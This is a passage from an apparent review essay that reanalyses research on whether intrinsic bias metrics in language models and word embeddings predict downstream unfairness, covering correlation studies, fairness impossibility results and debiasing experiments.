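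One of their examples contradicts the study they cite for it. They write that children below college age tweet about college more than adults of college age do, citing *Predicting age groups of Twitter users based on language and metadata features* (Morgan-Lopez, Kim and colleagues, 2017). That study found that "college" was a marker of users aged 18 to 24, and that using it less was a marker of those aged 13 to 17, who wrote more about "school", so both groups wrote about their own lives.

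Fiction also provides some evidence for in-group affinity on gender, the attribute Cabello and colleagues tested in real models. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) studied novels from about two centuries. Women were a quarter to a third of the prominent characters in men's novels and about half in women's, according to WIA Report's *Study Looks at the Gender of Characters in 200 Years of Fiction*. In the smaller sample of *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024), female authors wrote 85 female and 49 male characters, and male authors wrote 50 female and 133 male ones. These counts show how often people write about their own gender but provide little evidence about whether they do so in different ways, which matters more for the argument.

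Cabello and colleagues accept one exception, reclaimed slurs such as "queer". Members of the group use these words differently from outsiders, but slurs are too rare to explain widespread gaps in accuracy. Their examples show that the assumption can fail, especially when rival groups write about each other. They picked the examples to make that point, so the examples can't show how often the assumption fails.

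### The test on thirteen models

Cabello and colleagues then looked for a link in thirteen real models from the BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families, all of which fill in missing words. They measured how strongly each model associated gender with sixty occupations, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. They used the pronoun log-probability score and two adaptations of WEAT, one that puts each word in a bland sentence and one that uses the word alone. Positive values mean a skew towards men.

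The association metrics often disagreed. For albert-large-v2, the pronoun score was −1.58, towards women, while the two WEAT scores were 0.84 and 0.61, towards men. All three were statistically significant. These results may be compatible, because the pronoun score averages over all sixty occupations, while a WEAT effect size normally compares two sets of occupations. Naming a job could shift the model towards "she" on average, even if the model associates "he" more with stereotypically male jobs than with stereotypically female ones.

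To measure fairness, Cabello and colleagues used sentences with a missing word, such as one in which someone named Cal "whined and started to ___" after a three-hour wait. Men and women had filled in the blanks, and a model counts as fair if it predicts both groups' answers equally well. One measure of accuracy is how often the model's first guess matches the person's answer. The other, mean reciprocal rank, gives 1 point for a match on the first guess, half a point on the second, a third of a point on the third, and so on.

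The paper concludes that association bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but the direction of its fairness scale is a problem. The published figures are *gaps* between men and women, so values near zero are fairer. If association bias caused unfairness, models with more bias would have larger gaps, and the correlation would be positive. Cabello and colleagues instead expect a negative correlation and treat its absence as evidence of independence. That would make sense if they had reversed the gaps so that higher meant fairer, but they don't mention doing so.

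Of the six correlations calculated from the published figures, five are between −0.2 and +0.2. The sixth, between the context-free WEAT score and the gap in reciprocal rank, is +0.61, and a causal link would also produce a positive correlation. One result of that size among six could be chance. But thirteen models are too few for the five small correlations to rule out a moderate link, so the test is weaker evidence for independence than the paper's title suggests.

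### Fair to whom?

Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, distinguish "first-person fairness", which is fairness to a system's user, from "third-person fairness", which is fairness to the people it ranks, such as job applicants. A hiring audit measures third-person fairness, whereas the empirical fairness that Cabello and colleagues measured is a version of first-person fairness. For a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, they would compare sentences *by* women and men, and they say that comparing sentences *about* women and men measures something different.

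In the thought experiment, correcting the word "northern" does not help northerners as writers, but it can help them when others write about them. Suppose an employer runs the sentiment classifier on reference letters and turns down applicants whose letters look negative. A letter that describes an applicant as "northern" would count against that applicant. Correcting the word would remove this disadvantage, regardless of how northerners use the word themselves.

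The In-Group Affinity Assumption is therefore needed only to link association bias to accuracy for the people who write the text. A classifier that misses female surgeons because their biographies say "she" harms them no matter who wrote the biographies. (In résumé screening, both kinds of fairness matter because applicants usually write the text that describes them.) So the thought experiment doesn't refute the bias transfer hypothesis for hiring or lending.

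### When two biases offset each other

In hiring and lending, biases from different stages can offset each other, so removing one can widen the final gap. Suppose a model scores job applicants, and an association from pretraining lowers women's scores by 0.3, while fine-tuning labels that reflect an employer's past decisions raise them by 0.5. Women end up 0.2 ahead. If a developer tests only the pretrained model, finds the bias against women and removes it, women end up 0.5 ahead, which is two and a half times the original gap.

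If the labels had instead lowered women's scores by 0.5, the gap would have started at −0.8, and the same repair would have cut it to −0.5. The table adds two more cases:

| Effect of pretraining on women's scores | Effect of fine-tuning labels | Gap before the repair | Gap after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

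When both effects push in the same direction, removing the upstream one always narrows the gap. When they push in opposite directions, removing the upstream effect widens the gap if that effect is less than twice as large as the downstream one. In the last row, the upstream effect is three times as large, so removing it narrows the gap and reverses its direction.

Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, give a general formula for a decision followed by an outcome:

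disparity in the outcome = |a × c + b|

Here c is the gap between two groups in the first decision, a is how much that decision affects the outcome, and b is the gap the second stage adds by itself. The researchers tried several values of b on Adult, a dataset of people's incomes, with gender as the group. They used the income records as a stand-in for the first decision and generated the second stage artificially. They then applied an existing method that makes the first decision roughly independent of gender, which leaves a disparity of about |b|.

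When both stages shifted the disparity in the same direction, this repair roughly halved it, from about 0.23 to 0.12. When the second stage had a larger effect in the opposite direction, the repair nearly tripled the disparity, from about 0.06 to 0.17. When the second stage cancelled half of the first stage's effect, the disparity stayed close to 0.05 in size but moved to the other group, a change that the absolute value hides. Ravishankar and colleagues chose b to produce each case, so these results illustrate the arithmetic but don't show which case is common.

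If a is 0 in the formula, the first decision doesn't affect the outcome, and neither does repairing it. Fine-tuning can come close to this case because it often adjusts the same weights that hold the upstream association. With enough labelled examples, a classifier may learn whatever gap is in its labels, regardless of the association it started with.

*AI Supply Chains* (2025) studies a simplified setting in which fine-tuning learns new weights for the features of an upstream model. It proves that fine-tuning can undo a fairness constraint imposed upstream. Even so, the constraint limits how well the downstream developer can combine accuracy with their own fairness goals. In more than 10,000 image classifiers trained to tell water birds from land birds, stronger upstream constraints were associated with worse trade-offs between accuracy and fairness downstream.

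### Why a clean first stage guarantees nothing

One response would be to make the upstream representation so neutral that nobody could build an unfair classifier on it. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee this for every task. The proof is short when fairness is measured by selection rates. Unless a rule gives everyone the same answer, there is some possible applicant pool in which it accepts everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other.

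Lechner and colleagues point out that most papers claiming to have built fair representations assume that the designer knows the data on which somebody will later judge fairness. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that, under more favourable conditions, a representation can satisfy seven group fairness criteria perfectly if both groups have the same proportion of qualified people, and approximately if they don't. But the developer of a general-purpose language model seldom knows who will apply for which job through it.

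Lechner and colleagues also show that the effect of removing a feature on fairness depends on the classifier's other features. Their example has twelve people, three qualified and three unqualified from each of two groups. One feature is present in exactly one of the three people in each category, so by itself it carries no information about group or qualification. They measure unfairness as the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates between the groups, for a classifier that is as accurate as its features allow. Deleting this feature lowers unfairness from 1/3 to 0 with one set of other features, but raises it from 0 to 1/6 with another. A developer therefore can't label a feature fair or unfair without knowing which other features a downstream user will combine it with.

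Similar problems arise when each part of a system is a separate decision. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, consider a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser who compete to show a person a single ad. Suppose the job advertiser bids for half of the women and half of the men, all equally qualified, which is fair. The household-goods advertiser always wins when it bids, and it bids for 60% of the women and 20% of the men because more of the women want its products. Then 20% of the women see the job ad, compared with 40% of the men. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible under any rule for choosing between the ads, and also that parts that seem unfair can form a fair system if combined carefully. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that a pipeline of individually fair parts can be arbitrarily unfair,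 even with just two stages.

The first stage can still matter a great deal. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) gives the example of a company that interviews only one or two candidates from a minority. Even if it hires them, the overall result is unfair, because the company can't hire anyone it removed at the first stage. The same problem arises when a language model filters résumés before a human reads them. The example applies less well to pretraining, since fine-tuning can teach a model things it didn't learn in pretraining.

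Apart from the last example, these arguments mainly show that stages *can* disagree. One applicant pool or one set of offsetting labels that makes them disagree is enough to prove that, but such cases might be uncommon. Pretraining text and employers' past decisions come from the same society, so their biases could usually point the same way, and removing the upstream bias would then usually help. Researchers have to measure real systems to find out how often stages disagree.

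### Conflicts within a single stage

Fairness criteria can also conflict when there is only one stage and one set of scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a system that estimates each person's probability of, say, doing well in a job. They examine three requirements:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% do well.
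- Balance for the positive class: the people who do well have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who do badly have the same average score in both groups.

Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who do well. Let x be the average score of those who do well and y the average score of those who do badly. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so

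p = p × x + (1 − p) × y

which rearranges to

p × (1 − x) = (1 − p) × y

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, both groups can satisfy the equation only when x is 1 and y is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore find that a system can meet all three requirements only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They also prove that a system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these cases.

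Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for yes-or-no labels. Her case is COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, and Chouldechova shows why with one equation:

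false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Suppose the PPV is 60% and the false negative rate is 40% in both groups. The false positive rate must then be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants.

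Unlike the existence proofs, this result shows that a conflict *must* occur when base rates are unequal and predictions are imperfect, and both conditions are common. An evaluator who checks calibration at one stage and error rates at the next could report that bias appeared between the two, even if no one's score had changed.

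## Studies that compare upstream and downstream scores across models

To find out how often the stages of real pipelines disagree, researchers usually score a set of models both upstream and downstream and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A positive correlation means that models with above-average upstream scores tend to have above-average downstream scores too.

*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) reviewed 36 papers, mostly on debiasing methods, and found that a third reported only intrinsic metrics. If those metrics don't track downstream bias, readers can't tell from those papers whether the methods help the people who use the finished systems.

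### Word embeddings with adjustable bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) began this line of research with static word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used the word2vec algorithm, which learns a list of numbers for each whole word, and fastText, which also learns from fragments of words. To vary the level of bias, they reduced it in some embeddings and increased it in others ("overbiasing").

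The researchers changed the bias in two ways. Dataset balancing removes sentences before training. It debiases by removing some that fit a stereotype, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper, and overbiases by removing some that contradict a stereotype. Attract-Repel adjusts finished embeddings by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart.

After each change, the researchers calculated WEAT, the word-level test that SEAT extends, using its standard lists of words about careers, family, maths, science and the arts. They then trained a downstream system on the embeddings. Some systems did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested these systems on WinoBias, which contains pairs of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she".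 The other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. For each system, the researchers measured gaps in precision and recall. In hate-speech detection, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall (also called the true positive rate) is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags.

The link between upstream and downstream scores was clearest in coreference. With word2vec, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gaps in both precision and recall, but with fastText there was no significant correlation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText's use of word fragments explains the difference, because changing one word also affects every other word that shares its fragments.

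For English hate speech, WEAT and recall seemed unrelated when data from the two methods of changing bias were combined. The correlation was moderately positive for Attract-Repel and moderately negative for dataset balancing, so the two cancelled out. This happened with both embedding algorithms. Two embeddings with the same WEAT score can therefore have different downstream gaps, depending on which method was used to change their bias.

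The two algorithms also produced opposite precision gaps with unmodified embeddings. The fastText system's precision was 10 points higher on tweets that targeted men than on tweets that targeted women, which means a larger share of its flags were false alarms when the tweets targeted women. The word2vec system's precision was 4 points lower on tweets that targeted men. Both systems had 6 points lower recall for hate aimed at men. The classifier design and the tweets were the same, so changing the embedding algorithm was enough to reverse the precision gap, but it did not change the recall gap.

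In Spanish, no test of gender bias gave a positive correlation, and precision with fastText gave a moderate negative one. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had fewer data points and had to rewrite the word lists. Nearly all the science and art nouns in the existing Spanish translation of WEAT were grammatically feminine (*ciencia*, *escultura*), which distorts any comparison with male and female words.

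Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Their results support that advice, but their paper's title is a little too strong, since the metrics did correlate for coreference with word2vec.

### Pretrained language models

As models such as BERT and GPT-2 replaced static embeddings, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on 19 of the newer models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. Their three intrinsic metrics were StereoSet, a version of the pronoun log-probability score, and CEAT, another descendant of WEAT. Their extrinsic metrics covered toxicity detectors built on the models and the toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes in text the models generated.

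Cao and colleagues calculated the variance of each metric's scores across groups, such as racial groups. Less variance means more equal treatment, so a link between upstream and downstream bias should produce a positive correlation. The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, with 11 positive, 13 negative and an average of 0.01. None of the five correlations for stereotypes was significant.

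Variance, like an absolute value, has no direction, so these correlations can't show whether upstream and downstream metrics pointed to the same group.

Delobelle and colleagues fine-tuned five models to predict occupations on Bias in Bios and compared the models' gender gaps with their scores on several intrinsic metrics. Most correlations were negative, which the paper describes as expected because the downstream score rises with bias. That explanation works only for intrinsic metrics whose scores fall as bias rises. A higher CrowS-Pairs score normally means more stereotyping, so a negative correlation there would mean that models with more stereotyping had smaller gender gaps.

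Their other experiments suggest that correlations are weak partly because SEAT scores depend on the sentences used. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations and scored each set with SEAT, placing the occupations in different bland sentences. The scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" were slightly negatively correlated, even though the sentences contain the same words. SEAT gave more consistent results when they used the embedding of the word itself instead of an embedding of the whole sentence.

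An unreliable test can't correlate strongly with anything. If a metric's reliability is the correlation between two versions of it, then, when the errors in the two metrics are unrelated,

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2)

Suppose an intrinsic metric has a reliability of 0.3 and an extrinsic metric 0.8. Even if the underlying biases were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the two metrics' scores would be only about 0.49. Extrinsic metrics can be unstable too. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes its text more random, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of its sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

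### Matching the metrics

Another objection to these studies is that the upstream and downstream tests often concern different biases. One standard WEAT list compares maths with the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs, so a model could have a strong stereotype about school subjects and a weak one about jobs. Two benchmarks for the same kind of bias can also differ in content. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) sorted 410 items about gender by the kind of stereotype they contain. It found that 53.5% of the CrowS-Pairs items were about roles and behaviours, compared with 22.0% in StereoSet, where attitudes and beliefs were the largest category.

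Cao and colleagues tried to fix such mismatches. They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in CEAT's original lists with non-toxic and toxic words from a dataset of online comments. Eight of the nine correlations between CEAT and the toxicity metrics rose and one stayed the same, and the average increased from 0.11 to 0.39. The largest rise was for gender bias in generated text, from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the nine were still not statistically significant. Comparing StereoSet and the downstream metrics on the same racial groups helped less, raising one correlation from −0.08 to 0.19 and another from −0.18 to 0.08.

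Orgad and Belinkov found a larger effect from using the same *text* for both metrics. They studied occupation classifiers trained on Bias in Bios with several debiasing strategies, such as balancing the genders or deleting gendered words. Their intrinsic metric was how easily a second, small classifier could extract a person's gender from the model's internal representations. This metric accounted for 57% of the variation in a downstream fairness gap when they calculated it on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but 2.5% when they calculated it on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025).

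This is good evidence that the choice of text matters, but we can learn little from it about pretraining, because the researchers examined the representations after fine-tuning. They compared a finished classifier's representations with its output, which a developer who has only the pretrained model can't do.

The gender balance of the test data can reverse the sign of a correlation. For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov compared the percentage of women in the training data with the precision gap between women and men. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test data. After they removed test biographies to balance the genders within each occupation, it was −0.89 with the same classifier.

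The reason is that precision depends on how common the occupation is among the people tested. In an invented example, a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male ones. It also mislabels 2% of women in other jobs as nurses, and 1% of men. There are 900 women and 900 men in other jobs:

| Nurses in the test data | Precision for women | Precision for men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
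| 90 women, 10 men | 82% | 47% | +35 points |
| 50 women, 50 men | 71% | 82% | −10 points |

In the original data, female nurses are so common that women's correct "nurse" labels outnumber the false ones. Balancing the data removes that advantage and reveals the classifier's greater tendency to label women as nurses. A study that uses precision as its downstream metric can therefore find a gender gap of either sign in the same model, depending on whether the data is balanced.

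### The reanalysis with matched word lists

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) revisited the experiment of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and took the words for WEAT from the downstream tests. For coreference, they used the jobs in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they selected words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about men and women. They made 45 embeddings with different levels of bias for each setting and calculated rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores.

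The table gives the correlations between WEAT and gender gaps in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The ranges cover the three standard word lists:

| Downstream test | word2vec, matched words | word2vec, standard words | fastText, matched words | fastText, standard words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference without grammatical clues | 0.83 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.10 |
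| Coreference with grammatical clues | 0.91 | −0.14 to −0.09 | 0.89 | −0.20 to −0.17 |
| Hate speech | 0.21 | −0.12 to −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

For coreference, there was almost no correlation with the standard words but a strong one with matched words. The results with standard words also did not reproduce the moderate correlation that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found for word2vec, so even their most positive result seems to depend on details of the experiment.

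Katô and Miyao found these strong correlations after using the matched words, along with similar words, both to change the embeddings and to measure them. They moved "he" and "she" relative to the same jobs that appear in the test, over a wide range of bias. WEAT can evidently detect this kind of change, but the results don't show whether it can rank unaltered embeddings, which probably differ much less.

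Hate speech remains the difficult case. Katô and Miyao point out that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so single-word associations may poorly predict a detector's decisions. They also argue that F1 may be the wrong downstream metric. If an embedding links men more closely with hateful words, a detector should flag more tweets about men. This would raise recall by catching more real hate speech and lower precision by producing more false positives, and the two effects would roughly cancel in F1.

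By this reasoning, one of the two gaps should correlate positively with WEAT and the other negatively, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had looked for positive correlations in every case. Katô and Miyao tested gender and race with both embedding algorithms. All eight correlations for precision and recall had the predicted sign, but they were small, with absolute values between 0.09 and 0.33, and only one was significant. There may be a real link, but it is too weak to be useful to a developer.

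### Artificial tests and realistic tasks

Matching a test's wording to the downstream task's is harder when people use a model for many purposes. Lum and colleagues used the same three metrics to score an artificial test and three realistic writing tasks, all about gender and occupation. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split between men and women, in either direction. Skew is how much more often the model produces men than women. Stereotype is how much more often a character's gender matches the stereotype for their job than contradicts it.

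Across seven models from the Llama-2 and Flan-PaLM families, the rank correlations between the artificial test and each task were:

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Descriptions of imaginary product users | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English-language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12. Correlations between pairs of realistic tasks were also low, averaging 0.04 to 0.18. It is therefore doubtful that a model has a single level of gender bias that a better test could reveal. A model might write balanced bedtime stories but unbalanced language exercises, and a teacher who checked only the stories would learn little about the exercises.

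Some of the evidence that the artificial test picks out the least biased model no better than chance is hard to interpret, because Lum and colleagues counted the model with the *lowest* skew or stereotype score as the least biased, even when the score was below zero. By that rule, a model that wrote only about women would have the best possible skew. The neutrality metric avoids this problem. On that metric, the artificial test chose the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, but it still poorly predicted how the models ranked on the realistic tasks.

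### Why prompt-based metrics disagree

Some extrinsic metrics score how a model continues a text about a social group. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compares three of them, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten models such as GPT-2 and Pythia. The correlations between metrics were only 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion.

They give six reasons. Three concern the prompts' grammar, their wording, and the kind of text they come from. Paraphrasing BOLD's prompts alone substantially changed the models' religion scores. The metrics also count different things, such as hurtful words or overall toxicity, and some prompts are more likely than others to provoke a hostile answer. Finally, the metrics cover different groups of people. BOLD's gender prompts are about American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias includes transgender and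 non-binary people.

Zayed and colleagues then had other language models paraphrase the prompts, tried many combinations, and kept those for which the metrics agreed best. The correlations rose to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion. These figures show how much the choice of prompts can change the correlation, but they are poor evidence that the metrics now measure the same bias. If a researcher compared two unrelated metrics on ten models using 1,000 independent sets of prompts, about five sets would produce a correlation above 0.76 by chance. To show that the selected prompts are better, one would have to test them on models that were not used to select them.

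### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The studies before 2025 used models that few people would now choose for a product, and most used fine-tuning. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as showing weak links between upstream and downstream scores under fine-tuning, including in the 13-model test by Cabello and colleagues, and stronger links under prompting. That pattern would make sense, because prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

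*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes the conflicting findings to mismatched metrics and uses a single signed metric before and after prompting. An occupation's score is negative if the model leans towards women and positive if it leans towards men. The correlation between the two sets of scores is meant to show whether the biases keep their direction. Using one metric removes the mismatch, but a correlation can't establish direction because it would still be 1 if a prompt shifted every occupation's score equally far towards women.

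Some recent results are more favourable to intrinsic metrics. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduces BiasLens, which calculates bias from a model's internal representations of concepts. On two of Google's Gemma 2 models, BiasLens correlated positively with every behavioural metric in the study, and almost perfectly with the absolute gap in F1. An absolute gap measures only how large a bias is, so this correlation doesn't show agreement on whom the bias disadvantages. BiasLens also correlated with SEAT, at 0.79 and 0.73, but the researchers kept only occupations with a significant bias for that comparison, and dropping cases near neutral tends to raise a correlation.

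In the 2026 master's thesis *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour examined seven BERT-type models before and after fine-tuning them to detect toxic comments. The strong correlations were between metrics measured after fine-tuning, including one between an embedding test and the gap in false positive rates. Orgad and Belinkov also found agreement between internal and output metrics in a fine-tuned model.

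Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, with Chilean surnames that suggest social class. In the association test, each model divided 100 probability points among universities or schools of different status, given only a surname. In the decision test, each model scored invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The candidates' records were identical except for the name.

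The models rated elite surnames 6 to 62 points more likely to be high-status than common ones, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. This difference hardly affected their decisions. In five models, the gap in scores between candidates with elite and common surnames was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names.

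Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision gap was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly positive or clearly negative. The published correlation uses gaps in raw points, but dividing each model's gap by the spread of its scores, using figures that Abdullah X also provides, changes it to about −0.19. When nearly all the gaps are close to zero, most of the differences between models are noise, which no upstream metric could predict.

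The results for single models are more informative than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but scored candidates with elite surnames only 0.01 points lower than those with common ones. A strong association therefore doesn't have to affect a decision. The main tasks specified how to weight each qualification, which limits how much a name can affect the score. But a version without those weights also produced no significant gaps between elite and common names after correction for multiple tests.

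### Sample size, cause and direction

Most of these studies are too small to distinguish a moderate correlation from none. The table shows how large a correlation has to be to reach the usual 5% level of significance:

| Study | Models or embeddings | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues | 5 | 0.88 |
| Lum and colleagues (ranks) | 7 | 0.79 |
| Abdullah X | 8 | 0.71 |
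| Zayed and colleagues | 10 | 0.63 |
| Cao and colleagues | 19 | 0.46 |
| Katô and Miyao (ranks) | 45 | 0.29 |

Even these thresholds are optimistic. Seven of the models that Cao and colleagues tested couldn't be used for the text-generation metrics, which leaves twelve and raises the threshold to 0.58. Models from one family also share training data and design, so three sizes of Llama-2 provide less information than three unrelated models would. A correlation of 0.4 could be useful to a developer and still go undetected in most of these studies. Finding no significant correlation is therefore a good reason not to rely on an intrinsic metric, but it is weak evidence that upstream bias has no effect.

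Comparing more models wouldn't settle whether upstream bias causes downstream bias. Existing models differ in size, training text and post-training, and any of these could affect both scores. For example, a developer who cleans the pretraining text may also take more care over post-training. Upstream and downstream bias would then fall together, even if neither affected the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, and Katô and Miyao, come closer to testing this because they changed the embeddings directly.

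Upstream bias can also affect downstream bias without the two being correlated across models. Suppose pretraining lowers women's scores by 1, 2 and 3 points in three models, and the developers notice and raise them by the same amounts in post-training. All three models end with a gap of zero, so downstream bias doesn't vary with upstream bias. Without the correction, each point of upstream bias would have lowered women's downstream scores by a point.

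A correlation across models also doesn't show which group a particular model harms. All seven of Hosseinpour's fine-tuned models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often when the comments mentioned men than when they mentioned women, which a correlation across those models would not reveal. Even when two metrics are strongly correlated, a model that scores as neutral on one may not score as neutral on the other. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, an embedding with a WEAT score of 0 still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

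The English hate-speech results show how this can mislead someone who is trying to remove bias. Recall was initially 6 points lower for hate aimed at men than for hate aimed at women, so the gap started at −6 if it is men's recall minus women's, as Katô and Miyao define it. With Attract-Repel, WEAT and the gap were positively correlated, so a lower WEAT score would tend to push the gap further below zero. With dataset balancing, the correlation was negative, which looks "wrong", but a lower WEAT score would tend to bring the gap closer to zero and make the detector more equal.

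## Experiments that change bias upstream and measure the effect downstream

To test whether upstream bias causes downstream bias, researchers can change the bias in one pretrained model, adapt the original and the changed version to the same task, and compare the finished systems.

Steed and colleagues ran such an experiment to test the bias transfer hypothesis. They also describe a second version of the hypothesis, in which the pretrained model mostly determines how much harm the fine-tuned systems do. Developers usually want to know whether removing a bias upstream will reduce the harm, which is a more practical question and can have a different answer. Pretraining could contribute to a hiring gap without being its main cause, and a debiasing method could lower a bias score without removing whatever produces the gap.

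### Biographies and toxic comments

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. For occupation prediction, they used a version of the biographies without pronouns, so the classifier could detect gender only from other clues, such as the word "mother". Upstream, they subtracted the pronoun log-probability score for "he" from the score for "she" for each of 28 occupations, so a positive value links the occupation with "she". Downstream, they divided the true positive rate for "she" biographies by the rate for "he" biographies.

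The other task was detecting toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers studied 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Upstream, they had RoBERTa fill in the blank in sentences about people from each group and measured how negative its 20 most likely words were. Downstream, they compared how often the classifier flagged harmless comments containing each term with how often it flagged harmless comments overall.

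They then changed one part of the pipeline at a time. In some runs they skipped pretraining and began from random weights, or added random noise to the embeddings. In others they applied SentenceDebias, which finds the directions in embedding space that separate words like "he" and "she" and subtracts them, and they scaled the subtraction up to fifty times the normal amount. They also changed the fine-tuning data by balancing "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation or by removing mentions of the identity terms.

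The table compares the biases before and after each change. The numbers are correlations across the 28 occupations or the 50 identity terms, so a value near 1 means that the pattern of bias stayed the same:

| Change | Upstream, occupations | Downstream, occupations | Upstream, toxicity | Downstream, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
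| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| SentenceDebias at 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 | | |
| Balanced biographies | | 0.94 | | |
| No mentions of identity terms | | | | 0.93 |

The most striking result is in the top row. Without pretraining, the occupation classifier was less accurate (80.4%, down from 86.3%) but had almost the same gaps in the same occupations, so the biographies alone were enough to produce them. Pretraining may still contribute in the normal case, because two sources can each be sufficient to cause a gap.

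These correlations don't show whether debiasing shrank the downstream gaps, since the correlation would still be 1 if every gap had halved. The gaps themselves are better evidence, and SentenceDebias hardly changed them. The classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, however strongly the method was applied.

Pretraining mattered more for toxicity. Skipping it, or adding noise, modestly reduced the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink. When the researchers removed all the identity terms from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained classifier kept nearly the same pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.93), while the classifier without pretraining lost it (0.09). The normally trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had learned this from insults on the web. If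 so, a bias did transfer from pretraining, and cleaning the fine-tuning data was not enough to remove it.

### What the correlation came from

In the unmodified model, upstream and downstream bias had a correlation of 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. These correlations fit the transfer hypothesis, but similarities between the training datasets could also explain them. The web pages used in pretraining and the biographies used in fine-tuning come from the same society, so a job associated with women in one dataset is probably associated with women in the other.

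To separate the two sources, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

log(true positive rate ratio) = b₁ × upstream score + b₂ × share of "she" biographies + adjustments for the test sentence and model version

The share of "she" biographies in each occupation represents bias in the fine-tuning data. Without this variable, the unmodified model had a positive b₁ (+0.043), as the transfer hypothesis predicts. With it, b₁ became −0.068, meaning that among occupations with equal shares of "she" biographies, those that RoBERTa linked more closely with "she" had slightly lower ratios. The share itself had a large positive coefficient, 0.485.

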